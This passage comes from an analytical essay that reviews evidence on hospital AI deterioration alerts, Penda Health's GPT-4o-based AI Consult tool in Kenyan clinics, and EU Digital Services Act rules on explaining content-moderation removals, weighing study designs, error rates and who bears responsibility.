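The program produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a ward nurse looking after five patients would get one about every 14 twelve-hour shifts. These alerts would add to all the other alarms on the ward, but would be too rare to give the nurse much practice in responding to them. Paulson and colleagues put the total at about 16,000 alerts a year across the 21 hospitals, or roughly 44 a day, which gives the remote team plenty of practice.

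The rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients, so they don't have to leave another patient to deal with an alert.

However, the model flags only 49% of the patients who deteriorate. The nurses receive no alert for the rest, so ward staff have to find those patients themselves. A better explanation would not help, because there is no output to explain. Escobar and colleagues' figures imply that roughly half of the deaths in hospital were among patients who never reached the alert threshold, although some of those deaths were probably expected.

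### Fewer deaths, for uncertain reasons

Kaiser introduced the program at the 19 hospitals outside the pilot one after another, between August 2016 and January 2019. This allowed Escobar and colleagues to compare 15,487 hospitalizations in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same threshold before the hospital joined the program. The researchers calculated the comparison patients' scores afterwards, so nobody had acted on those scores at the time.

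Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died with the program and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval, 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues estimate that the program reduced deaths by 3.8 percentage points among these patients, or three deaths per 1,000 of all ward patients. Patients with alerts also went to intensive care less often and left hospital sooner. Patients who never reached the threshold did about as well as before, so there is no sign that the response nurses' attention to others harmed them.

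These results cannot show how much of the benefit came from the model. A hospital that joined the program got the alerts, the remote nurses, training, a response team staffed to a common standard, and new procedures for rescue and palliative care. The staggered schedule helps to rule out a general improvement across Kaiser's hospitals, because some hospitals had joined while others were still waiting. But it only compares hospitals that had the whole program with hospitals that had none of it. Even if the software had been no better at choosing patients than the older scores that nurses work out by hand, having an experienced nurse free at all hours to examine the sickest patients might still have saved lives and produced the same results.

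To separate the model's effect from that of the extra nurses, Kaiser would have needed some hospitals with only the extra nurses and others with only the model. Randomizing the order in which hospitals joined would also have helped, but Kaiser did so only for the first three and chose the order of the other 16 on operational and geographic grounds.

Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, what treatments they gave, or how often patients' resuscitation instructions changed. This is puzzling, because the records should show earlier treatment if that was how the program worked. The researchers acknowledge that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could have produced the improvement.

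Two earlier trials by researchers in St. Louis come closer to isolating the effect of the alert. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013) tested whether notifying a nurse of the risk helped. The software identified patients at higher risk, as 10.4% of those with alerts died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But notifying the nurse reduced neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care.

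A year later, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested sending the alerts to the hospital's rapid-response team instead. The trial included 571 patients, and the researchers hid the alerts for the control group. Almost the same proportion of patients went to intensive care in both groups, 17.8% with the alerts and 18.2% without. Escobar and colleagues note that patients in the alert group had shorter stays but were no less likely to die in hospital.

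This is some evidence that sending an alert to a dedicated team isn't enough to make it work. But the trial was small. If its patients had died at the same rates as Kaiser's, the margin of error on the difference in death rates would have been about 6 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as Kaiser's.

### Automatic messages to response teams

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, removed the remote nurse from the chain. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score from 0 to 100 that the widely used Epic records software recalculates every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reaches 60, members of the hospital's rapid-response team get a text message that includes the main reason for the alert. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer, told Becker's Hospital Review in 2024 that the messages bypass the bedside nurse and the attending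 physician because the planners thought this would reduce administrative work and avoid delays in care.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports on a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, published in *NEJM AI* in July. The share who died fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterward. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Hospital staff called the response team in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

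The fall is about as large as Kaiser's, without anyone in a remote office to read charts first. But the study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, which is a weaker design than Kaiser's staggered one because the system also gets credit for anything else that improved in the meantime. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic messages. The senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The paper ends by calling for research into which features of response teams lead to a successful rescue, according to *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026).

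Robert Gallo of Stanford University and his colleagues found a better comparison group for alerts based on the same index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) uses regression discontinuity, a method that compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These patients are about equally sick, but only those above the threshold set off an alert. If the two groups fare differently, the alert and the response to it are the likely cause, because a general change in hospital culture would affect both groups. The alerts prompted nurses and physicians to review the patient together. Inside Precision Medicine's *AI Tool Can Predict Hospitalized Patients at Risk of Deterioration* reports that the risk of an emergency outcome fell by 10.4 percentage points.

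That is strong evidence that an alert plus a set response can help, at least for patients near the threshold, but it doesn't separate the alert's effect from the response's. Escalations in care are also hard to interpret as a measure of success, because an escalation can mean that staff noticed a problem early or that they let it become an emergency. Gallo and colleagues wanted fewer escalations, but RWJBarnabas's response teams were busier after the change, and Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* presents a 43% higher likelihood of escalation as good news because fewer patients died.

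### A score that the whole care team can see

The best evidence that hospitals do not need a dedicated team comes from CONCERN, a system that analyses nurses' behaviour. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more in the record. Sometimes they are uneasy because they have noticed a change in colour or alertness that does not yet show in the vital signs. The software looks for these patterns and gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon, similar to AI Consult's alerts in Kenya. Every nurse, physician and other prescriber on the patient's team can see the icon in the patient list and double-click it for details of the prediction.

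*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the system in four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to show the icons and 37 to carry on as usual. The hospitals did not change their rules about when to escalate a patient's care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and was published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the death rate was 0.55% with the icons and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icons.

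Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely with the icons. This may be how the system saved lives, since doctors who notice trouble early can move the patient sooner. But the extra transfers also make the death count harder to interpret, because the analysis in the 2024 preprint followed each patient only until the first serious event. A patient who made an unplanned move to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Because the icon group had more transfers, more of its deaths may have gone uncounted. This would have to have happened often to explain the whole result, since the icon group had about 130 fewer deaths than expected at the other group's rate.

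Even with that doubt, CONCERN is a serious counterexample to the view that alerts work only with dedicated staff. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) is another. In that randomized trial, 39 physicians responsible for 15,965 patients received AI reports on patients' heart traces, with a warning if the risk of death was high. The trial met its primary outcome. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, note that the benefit was concentrated in patients the algorithm rated high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

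The treating team does not always respond, though. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, review after an alert was optional, and staff reassessed or treated only 1,409 of the 2,906 flagged patients (48.4%) within 24 hours. Those patients had about half as many cardiac arrests on the ward as the rest. This is weak evidence that the reviews helped, because staff chose whom to reassess. For example, they may have skipped patients they knew they could not help, which would make the reviews look more effective than they were.

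### Nurses who have to pass the alert on

Using an intermediary depends on two staff members cooperating, often by phone. At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, this cooperation turned out to be much of the work.

Duke's Sepsis Watch uses deep learning to estimate which patients in the emergency department have sepsis or will soon develop it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how a nurse monitors the results on an iPad. If a patient's risk is high, the nurse calls the patient's emergency physician and states the risk category. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks the treatment on the iPad until it is complete. The nurse knows the software's assessment but usually has not seen the patient. The physician, who has seen the patient, decides whether to treat.

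*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that nurses ran into problems when they followed the instruction to call immediately about every high-risk patient. Each call meant interrupting a busy doctor in another department, usually someone with higher status, to suggest that the doctor might have missed something. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, found that the nurses dealt with these professional hierarchies by thinking carefully about how to communicate each score. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses learned the doctors' schedules and gauged their mood by asking how they were doing. None of this was part of the software, and Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work.

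The effort seems to have improved the treatment that patients received. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that the hospital has doubled its performance on a three-hour measure from the federal sepsis protocol since Sepsis Watch began in November 2018. Faster treatment should help patients, but the measure does not include deaths.

The complaints were harsher at a 700-bed teaching hospital studied by researchers at the Medical College of Wisconsin. As at Kaiser, a central team of experienced nurses monitored a commercial early warning system around the clock, but this team telephoned the patient's bedside nurse, which Kaiser's remote nurses did not do. Braun, Singh and colleagues held 28 focus groups with 227 of these bedside nurses a year after the program began and reported the results in *Nursing implications of an early warning system implemented to reduce adverse events*.

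The bedside nurses' main complaint was that the calls came too late. The software relied on measurements they had entered themselves, often half an hour to two and a half hours after taking them. One nurse said that when a caller asked whether she knew about a patient's high heart rate, she replied, "Yeah! I just put it in!" Others said the phone kept ringing while they were dealing with the emergency that had set off the alert.

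The nurses also considered most of the alerts wrong. Some alerts came from subjective entries, such as a note that a patient was in a bad mood, while patients who were plainly collapsing set off none. When a patient was not in immediate danger, the nurses often did not know what they were supposed to do about the call. They felt that the program undervalued their skill at observing patients in person, and many wanted the hospital to spend the money on more nurses for the response team. A minority thought that an additional check on patients could only help.

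Focus groups record what nurses believe, and Braun and colleagues did not measure whether the program saved lives. Nurses probably remember an irritating call better than a useful one. But the researchers cite another study that supports the complaint about timing. In more than 90% of cases in that study, medical teams knew about the deterioration before the alert. The hospital later told its central team not to call when the record showed treatment was under way.

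### Reasons compared with a duty to respond

Most of these systems pass on a risk and very little about its cause:

| System | Who gets the alert | What comes with the score | What the recipient has to do | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse, then response nurse | The remote nurse's reading of the chart | Follow a set protocol | Lower (staggered rollout) |
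| RWJBarnabas | Response team | The main reason for the alert | Assess the patient | Lower (before and after) |
| CONCERN | Everyone on the care team | Details after a double-click | Nothing new | Lower (randomized) |
| Sepsis Watch | Nurse, then emergency physician | A risk category | Nurse calls, physician decides | Not measured here |
| Wisconsin hospital | Remote nurse, then bedside nurse | Often the value that set off the alert | Take the call, with the next step often unclear | Not measured here |

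The developers of Sepsis Watch deliberately gave explanations a low priority. Sendak and colleagues point out that doctors routinely act on laboratory tests without knowing how the tests work, because they trust the system that checks the laboratory. Doctors also disagree about what sepsis is, so it is unclear what a correct explanation of a sepsis score would contain. The team instead tried to earn trust by testing the model on Duke's own patients, documenting it thoroughly and working with the staff who would use it.

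A risk alert arguably needs less explanation than a diagnosis does. The doctors in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues had to decide whether to believe an answer, whereas a nurse who gets a risk alert only has to decide whether to examine the patient. The examination gives much better evidence than the software could, and a false alert usually takes up only a few minutes of the nurse's time.

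A reason can also be accurate but useless, as the Wisconsin nurses found. Callers often told them which value had set off the alert, but this changed nothing because the nurses already knew it. It would have been more useful to tell them what might be wrong with the patient and what to do next. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes a test at the University of Virginia of a display that uses continuous data from bedside monitors and presents the risk visually, but it too is designed to communicate the risk of an event.

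None of these studies varied the reasons while keeping the response the same, so they cannot show how much an explanation adds. Deaths fell at Kaiser even though the ward staff saw neither scores nor reasons, which suggests that an explanation isn't essential. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI systems in use in hospitals and clinics, and concluded that benefit seems to depend as much on how hospitals route alerts and act on them as on the model's accuracy.

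If the CONCERN result is right, an assigned duty to respond isn't essential either. In both CONCERN and Kaiser's program, the alert gives someone information they lacked and could use. CONCERN lets a physician see that the nurses are worried. Kaiser's alerts direct a nurse with free time to a patient they might not otherwise have visited. The Wisconsin program, by contrast, sent nurses' own measurements back to them while they were busy. This difference may explain the results, but that is a guess from a few very different studies, and the 2014 trial in St. Louis does not fit it well, unless that trial was too small.

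A set duty also makes clear who is responsible. When a whole team can see an icon, each member may assume someone else will respond. Kaiser instead assigns each step to a particular role and has the remote nurse check that the others have followed the protocol. At Duke, the nurse is responsible for calling the physician but cannot order treatment. If the physician dismisses the call and the patient dies, the nurse could face blame for not being persuasive enough, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

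Braun and colleagues note that Kaiser's remote nurses may decide not to pass an alert on. If a nurse misjudges a chart and holds back a true alert, nobody on the ward can correct the mistake, because nobody there can see the score. The remote nurse is then responsible for a patient they have never met and know only from the written record.

However, hiding the scores protects against false reassurance. A ward nurse who sees a green icon may assume the patient is safe, as some clinicians seem to have done when software withheld its diagnosis. That assumption would be dangerous with a model that misses half of all deteriorations. Kaiser's ward staff never see a low score, so they have less reason to stop watching a patient.

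## A background checker that warns clinicians in Kenyan clinics

Unlike Kaiser's software, which monitors patients, AI Consult checks clinicians. The program, used by a chain of clinics in Nairobi, analyses what a clinician types during a visit. When it finds a likely mistake, it warns the clinician and gives a reason.

The clinics belong to Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 sites that offer primary and urgent care 24 hours a day. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who are not doctors. They study for three years, work for a year under supervision, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Vyonne Njeri, one of Penda's clinical officers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

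### What the clinician sees

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program works. The record has five important fields: the patient's main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician finishes typing in one and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

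- Green means no concerns. A small tick appears and nothing else happens.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to view and acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the plan or leave it alone. If they change it, the model checks the record again.

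OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and very small red blood cells. An alert flagged that these results indicated anaemia, which the diagnosis left out, and suggested looking for a cause such as iron deficiency. The clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the record. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

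These reasons are about the patient, whereas the heatmaps in the *JAMA* experiment were about the model. A clinician can check them by looking at the blood result again or listening with a stethoscope. Fok and Weld would count that as a useful explanation, because it makes the warning easy to verify. It also matters less whether the explanation is faithful, because the haemoglobin is still low even if something else in the record led the model to raise the alert.

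### From a button to a background check

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button and choose what kind of feedback they wanted. Korom and colleagues reported that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed the system's logs and found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months.

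Their interviews help explain why clinicians didn't ask more often. Many used the tool for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to click the button. Some also trusted the tool less after it recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Obong’o and colleagues advise developers to look for alternatives to waiting for clinicians to ask.

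The second version, released in January 2025, runs on every visit without the clinician having to ask, so Penda had to decide when it should interrupt. Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore moved the check to the moment the clinician leaves a field.

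Checking too early also caused trouble. In testing, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the next section, which the clinician had not finished writing. That check could produce another red alert, and so on. The engineers changed the trigger to stop this.

Penda set the thresholds mostly by putting examples of red, yellow and green cases in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert, and at first so did gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues consider the alerts about history reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how the clinics took notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also stopped alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take. Penda added the green tick after testing showed that, without it, clinicians waited in case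 an alert was coming.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups, which together included 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The published figures imply that the physicians still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

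The colours were informative about most kinds of error. Where the final colour for treatment was red, the physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. Diagnosis errors followed the same pattern at lower rates, but the error rate for tests was about 30% whatever the colour. A clinician who took a green tick as approval of the treatment would therefore be wrong about a third of the time, in the physicians' opinion.

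That opinion was uncertain, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups, so it doesn't undermine the result much. A bigger problem is that the physicians rated notes, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

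*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, shows that better notes do not always mean better care. Twenty-one health workers at two clinics in Kano drafted care plans and revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The result may not apply to Penda, because the health workers in Kano were not treating the patients and the tool commented on a finished plan.

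### What encouragement from managers added

Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one category still red because the clinician had not seen the alert or had not resolved the problem. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded the alerts it would have given without showing them, which made a comparison possible.

In the first weeks, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference. Managers then discussed real cases in training sessions, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. Some were surprised by their ranking. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

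The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% in the main period. Only part of this improvement came from the managers' encouragement. During the first month, Penda also fixed technical faults that had made alerts slow or unreliable, and clinicians got used to the tool. The study cannot separate these causes. Encouragement also didn't help everybody, as the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end.

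Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool was teaching clinicians. They may be right, but clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Ranking them by their unresolved alerts gives them a reason to do so, and neither the software nor the physicians who rated the notes could easily distinguish this from real improvement.

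Responding to alerts took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in all 16 clinics to test whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

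Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were 23% lower. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, and the two groups of patients were spread quite differently across the clinics. The Pipeline clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the group without AI Consult and only 90 in the group with it. This imbalance probably explains the reversal, but it is also a reason not to rely heavily on the 23%.

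The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a much smaller reduction. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the US radio network NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The records did improve again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. But clinicians were no better at deciding which feverish patients needed antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest this may be because prescribing them for fever is a deeply ingrained habit.

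They offer several reasons why better records didn't lead to a clear benefit for patients. Much of what happens to a patient depends on things outside the clinic. Penda already audits its clinicians, which leaves less to improve. Colleagues in the two groups worked side by side and may have picked up ideas from each other. Two weeks may have been too short to see a benefit. Finally, clinicians were free to ignore the advice, and the trial added no incentives or enforcement.

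### A thousand red alerts

The panel of family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. For each, they rated the advice, noted whether the clinician had followed it, and judged whether that decision was justified.

| The panel's finding | Alerts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neither good nor bad | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
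| Clinician followed it fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's decision justified | 284 |
| Clinician's decision not justified | 716 |

Good warnings that clinicians did not fully follow were more common than poor warnings. Of the 1,000 warnings, 918 were good and 82 were poor or neutral. Clinicians fully followed only 195 warnings of any quality, so they did not fully follow at least 723 of the good ones. They did not respond at all to at least 150 good warnings.

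A better model would therefore have limited effect on what happens after a red alert. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, but its advice in these cases was already mostly sound. A newer model might help more by catching errors that GPT-4o marked green, which do not show up in a review of red alerts.

In most of the unjustified decisions, clinicians followed some or all of the advice. They ignored only 232 warnings, so this was true of at least 484 of the 716 decisions. A clinician might add a missing diagnosis to the record but leave the prescription unchanged. The number of errors the alerts corrected depends on which parts of the advice clinicians followed, and the published totals don't include that information.

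The trial's discussion does not address the 71.6% figure directly, beyond the general point that clinicians engaged with the tool to varying degrees and nobody made them comply. Other evidence suggests more specific reasons. In the earlier study, some clinicians wrote up a visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late to change much. Survey respondents complained of too many prompts and of advice that kept changing. One said the tool gave a red alert for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, and a busy person would skim advice like that.

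The panel may also have judged the clinicians too harshly. It worked from the record, whereas the clinicians had seen the patients and may have had good reasons that they didn't write down. The Nigerian results show how much a judgment made from notes can differ from one made after examining the patient. But even if half of the 716 decisions were defensible, that would leave 358 poor decisions after a red alert, compared with 82 alerts that were poor or neutral.

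### Who should have the last word

AI Consult leaves every decision to the clinician. The main argument for this is that the clinician can examine the patient and reject bad advice. The strength of that argument depends on how well clinicians do both.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the first version of the tool. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them. Clinicians followed that advice at least partly in 67 cases (58%), but by the researchers' count they acted on only 22% of beneficial advice. In 362 visits, they continued with a potentially harmful plan of their own even though the model had given helpful guidance.

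This looks like very poor filtering, as in the diagnostic trials where wrong AI advice misled doctors, but the 58% is probably too high. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the treatment stayed in the record, the clinician was counted as following harmful advice, but might have done the same without the tool. Still, Abaluck and colleagues also found poor filtering in Nigeria, where health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

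One alternative is to require a second person, such as a senior clinician on the phone, whenever a visit is about to end with a red alert unresolved. The best argument for this is the case of an infant in the 2025 study who came in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, and died. AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because early in the rollout the software did not display red alerts reliably or record acknowledgements. A second person who received the same alerts might have called the clinician.

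The workload would be considerable but feasible. The 15 clinics had about 660 visits a day of the kind the study covered. If 20% ended in red, as they did after managers stepped in, there would be about 130 calls a day. At an assumed five minutes each, those calls would take 11 hours of a senior clinician's time, or 22 hours at the 40% rate. Many of the calls would be worthwhile, since physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert for treatment.

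The rule could backfire, though. A clinician with a queue of patients might accept bad advice to avoid the call, or edit the notes until the alert turned yellow. Sterz and colleagues' warning about written justifications for overrides applies here. If clinicians had followed all 1,000 alerts in the trial exactly, they would have acted on 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice. Some might also check their own work less carefully if they expected a colleague to catch their mistakes. The rule would also have to depend on the alert's colour at the end of the visit, because a rule that applied only when a clinician rejected the advice outright would miss the many who followed part of it.

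A narrower rule seems more sensible. The clinician would keep the final say over most alerts, such as a missing detail in the history or a doubtful antibiotic. A second person would be required only for unresolved alerts about immediate danger, such as low oxygen or chest pain, where a wrong override could kill the patient before anyone reviewed it. This resembles Kaiser's use of remote nurses to follow up alerts. None of the Penda studies tested such a rule. The safety review by Agweyu and colleagues suggests trying a version in which only supervising physicians see the advice, but the clinician would then lose the chance to correct a mistake on the spot.

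For now, the clinician carries nearly all the responsibility. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator decided AI Consult was outside its scope, and treating clinicians in the trial kept full responsibility for their patients. This is fairer in one respect than many of Elish's cases, because the clinician can change the plan and usually gets a reason they can check. But the software also records that the clinician acknowledged the pop-up, which creates evidence against them. That record shows only that the warning was on the screen, and a clinician with six patients an hour may not have had time to read it.

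## Reasons given to users whose posts are removed

When Facebook removes a post, the user may get a reason and may see at once that it is wrong, but only Meta, which owns Facebook, can put the post back. The error gets corrected only if the user can persuade Meta. By contrast, a clinician who gets a warning from AI Consult can change the prescription immediately.

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets the rules for telling users why their posts were removed. These rules apply whether software or a human moderator removed the post, and they are separate from the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

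### One photograph, from removal to restoration

In December 2025, a photographer in Czechia who takes artistic nudes asked an outside body to review Facebook's removal of a picture. The picture showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes the case.

Article 17 of the DSA entitles a user in this position to a statement of reasons. The platform must state what it did to the post, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or platform rule the post broke, and how to appeal. The rule is nearly always the platform's own. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the share at 99% for the first half of 2025. In the photographer's case, the rule was Meta's policy on adult nudity.

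Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it may not decide complaints solely by automated means. That last rule is hard to check from outside the platform. A written question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asks the Commission how it enforces the rule.

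Even if a person reads the complaint, they may learn little from it. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. If the Commission was right, the photographer could not use Facebook's complaint form to make their best argument, that the nipples were blurred.

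Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified independent body instead of a court, and they don't have to complain to the platform first. The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit in Dublin. The centre asks the platform for the content, and its staff judge whether the decision followed the platform's policies. They looked at the photograph, disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer asked for a review.

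Platforms also have to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the database as a way to track moderation decisions almost in real time. It is useful for counting decisions, but it does not contain the posts, so a researcher who found the entry for the photograph could learn that Facebook had removed an image for nudity but not whether the removal was a mistake. The data also has quality problems and inconsistencies, which the Commission discussed with the largest platforms and national regulators on December 2, 2026.

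### What a 30% reversal rate means

In February 2026, the European Commission announced that users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect two years earlier. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The independent bodies handled far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

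In August 2026, the European Commission's public database listed 3.71 billion statements of reasons from the previous 180 days, or about 20.6 million a day. At that rate, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, and the 165 million that users contested would be about 1.1% of them.

Many of the 15 billion decisions do not concern anyone's speech. Kieran Maynard, whose site *DSA Transparency Database* re-analyses the data, notes that a few marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, counted 1.58 billion actions by eight large social media platforms over eight months around the 2024 European elections. At that rate, the eight platforms would take 4.7 billion actions in two years. Even if every contested decision came from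 these platforms, users would have contested only about 3.5% of the platforms' decisions. These figures come from different periods, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower, but users evidently do not contest the great majority of decisions.

The 30% therefore describes only the small group of decisions that users chose to appeal. People are more likely to appeal if they are sure they did nothing wrong, or if they earn their living from the account. Others don't bother, or don't know that they can. The platform's decision on appeal can also be wrong, whether it restores the post or keeps it down.

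The reversal rate is a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users contest 110 of the removals, and the platform rightly reverses 33 of those, or 30%. The reversal rate is 30% regardless of how many uncontested removals were wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 removals were wrong, appeals caught a third of the errors. If 500 were wrong, they caught under 7%, and if 2,000 were wrong, under 2%.

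The real figures allow a similarly wide range of error rates. If every reversal was right and every uncontested decision was correct, about 0.3% of the estimated 15 billion decisions were wrong. If uncontested decisions were wrong as often as contested ones, the error rate would be about 30%. The true rate is probably well below 30%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. To find out how far below, someone would have to review a random sample of decisions alongside the posts.

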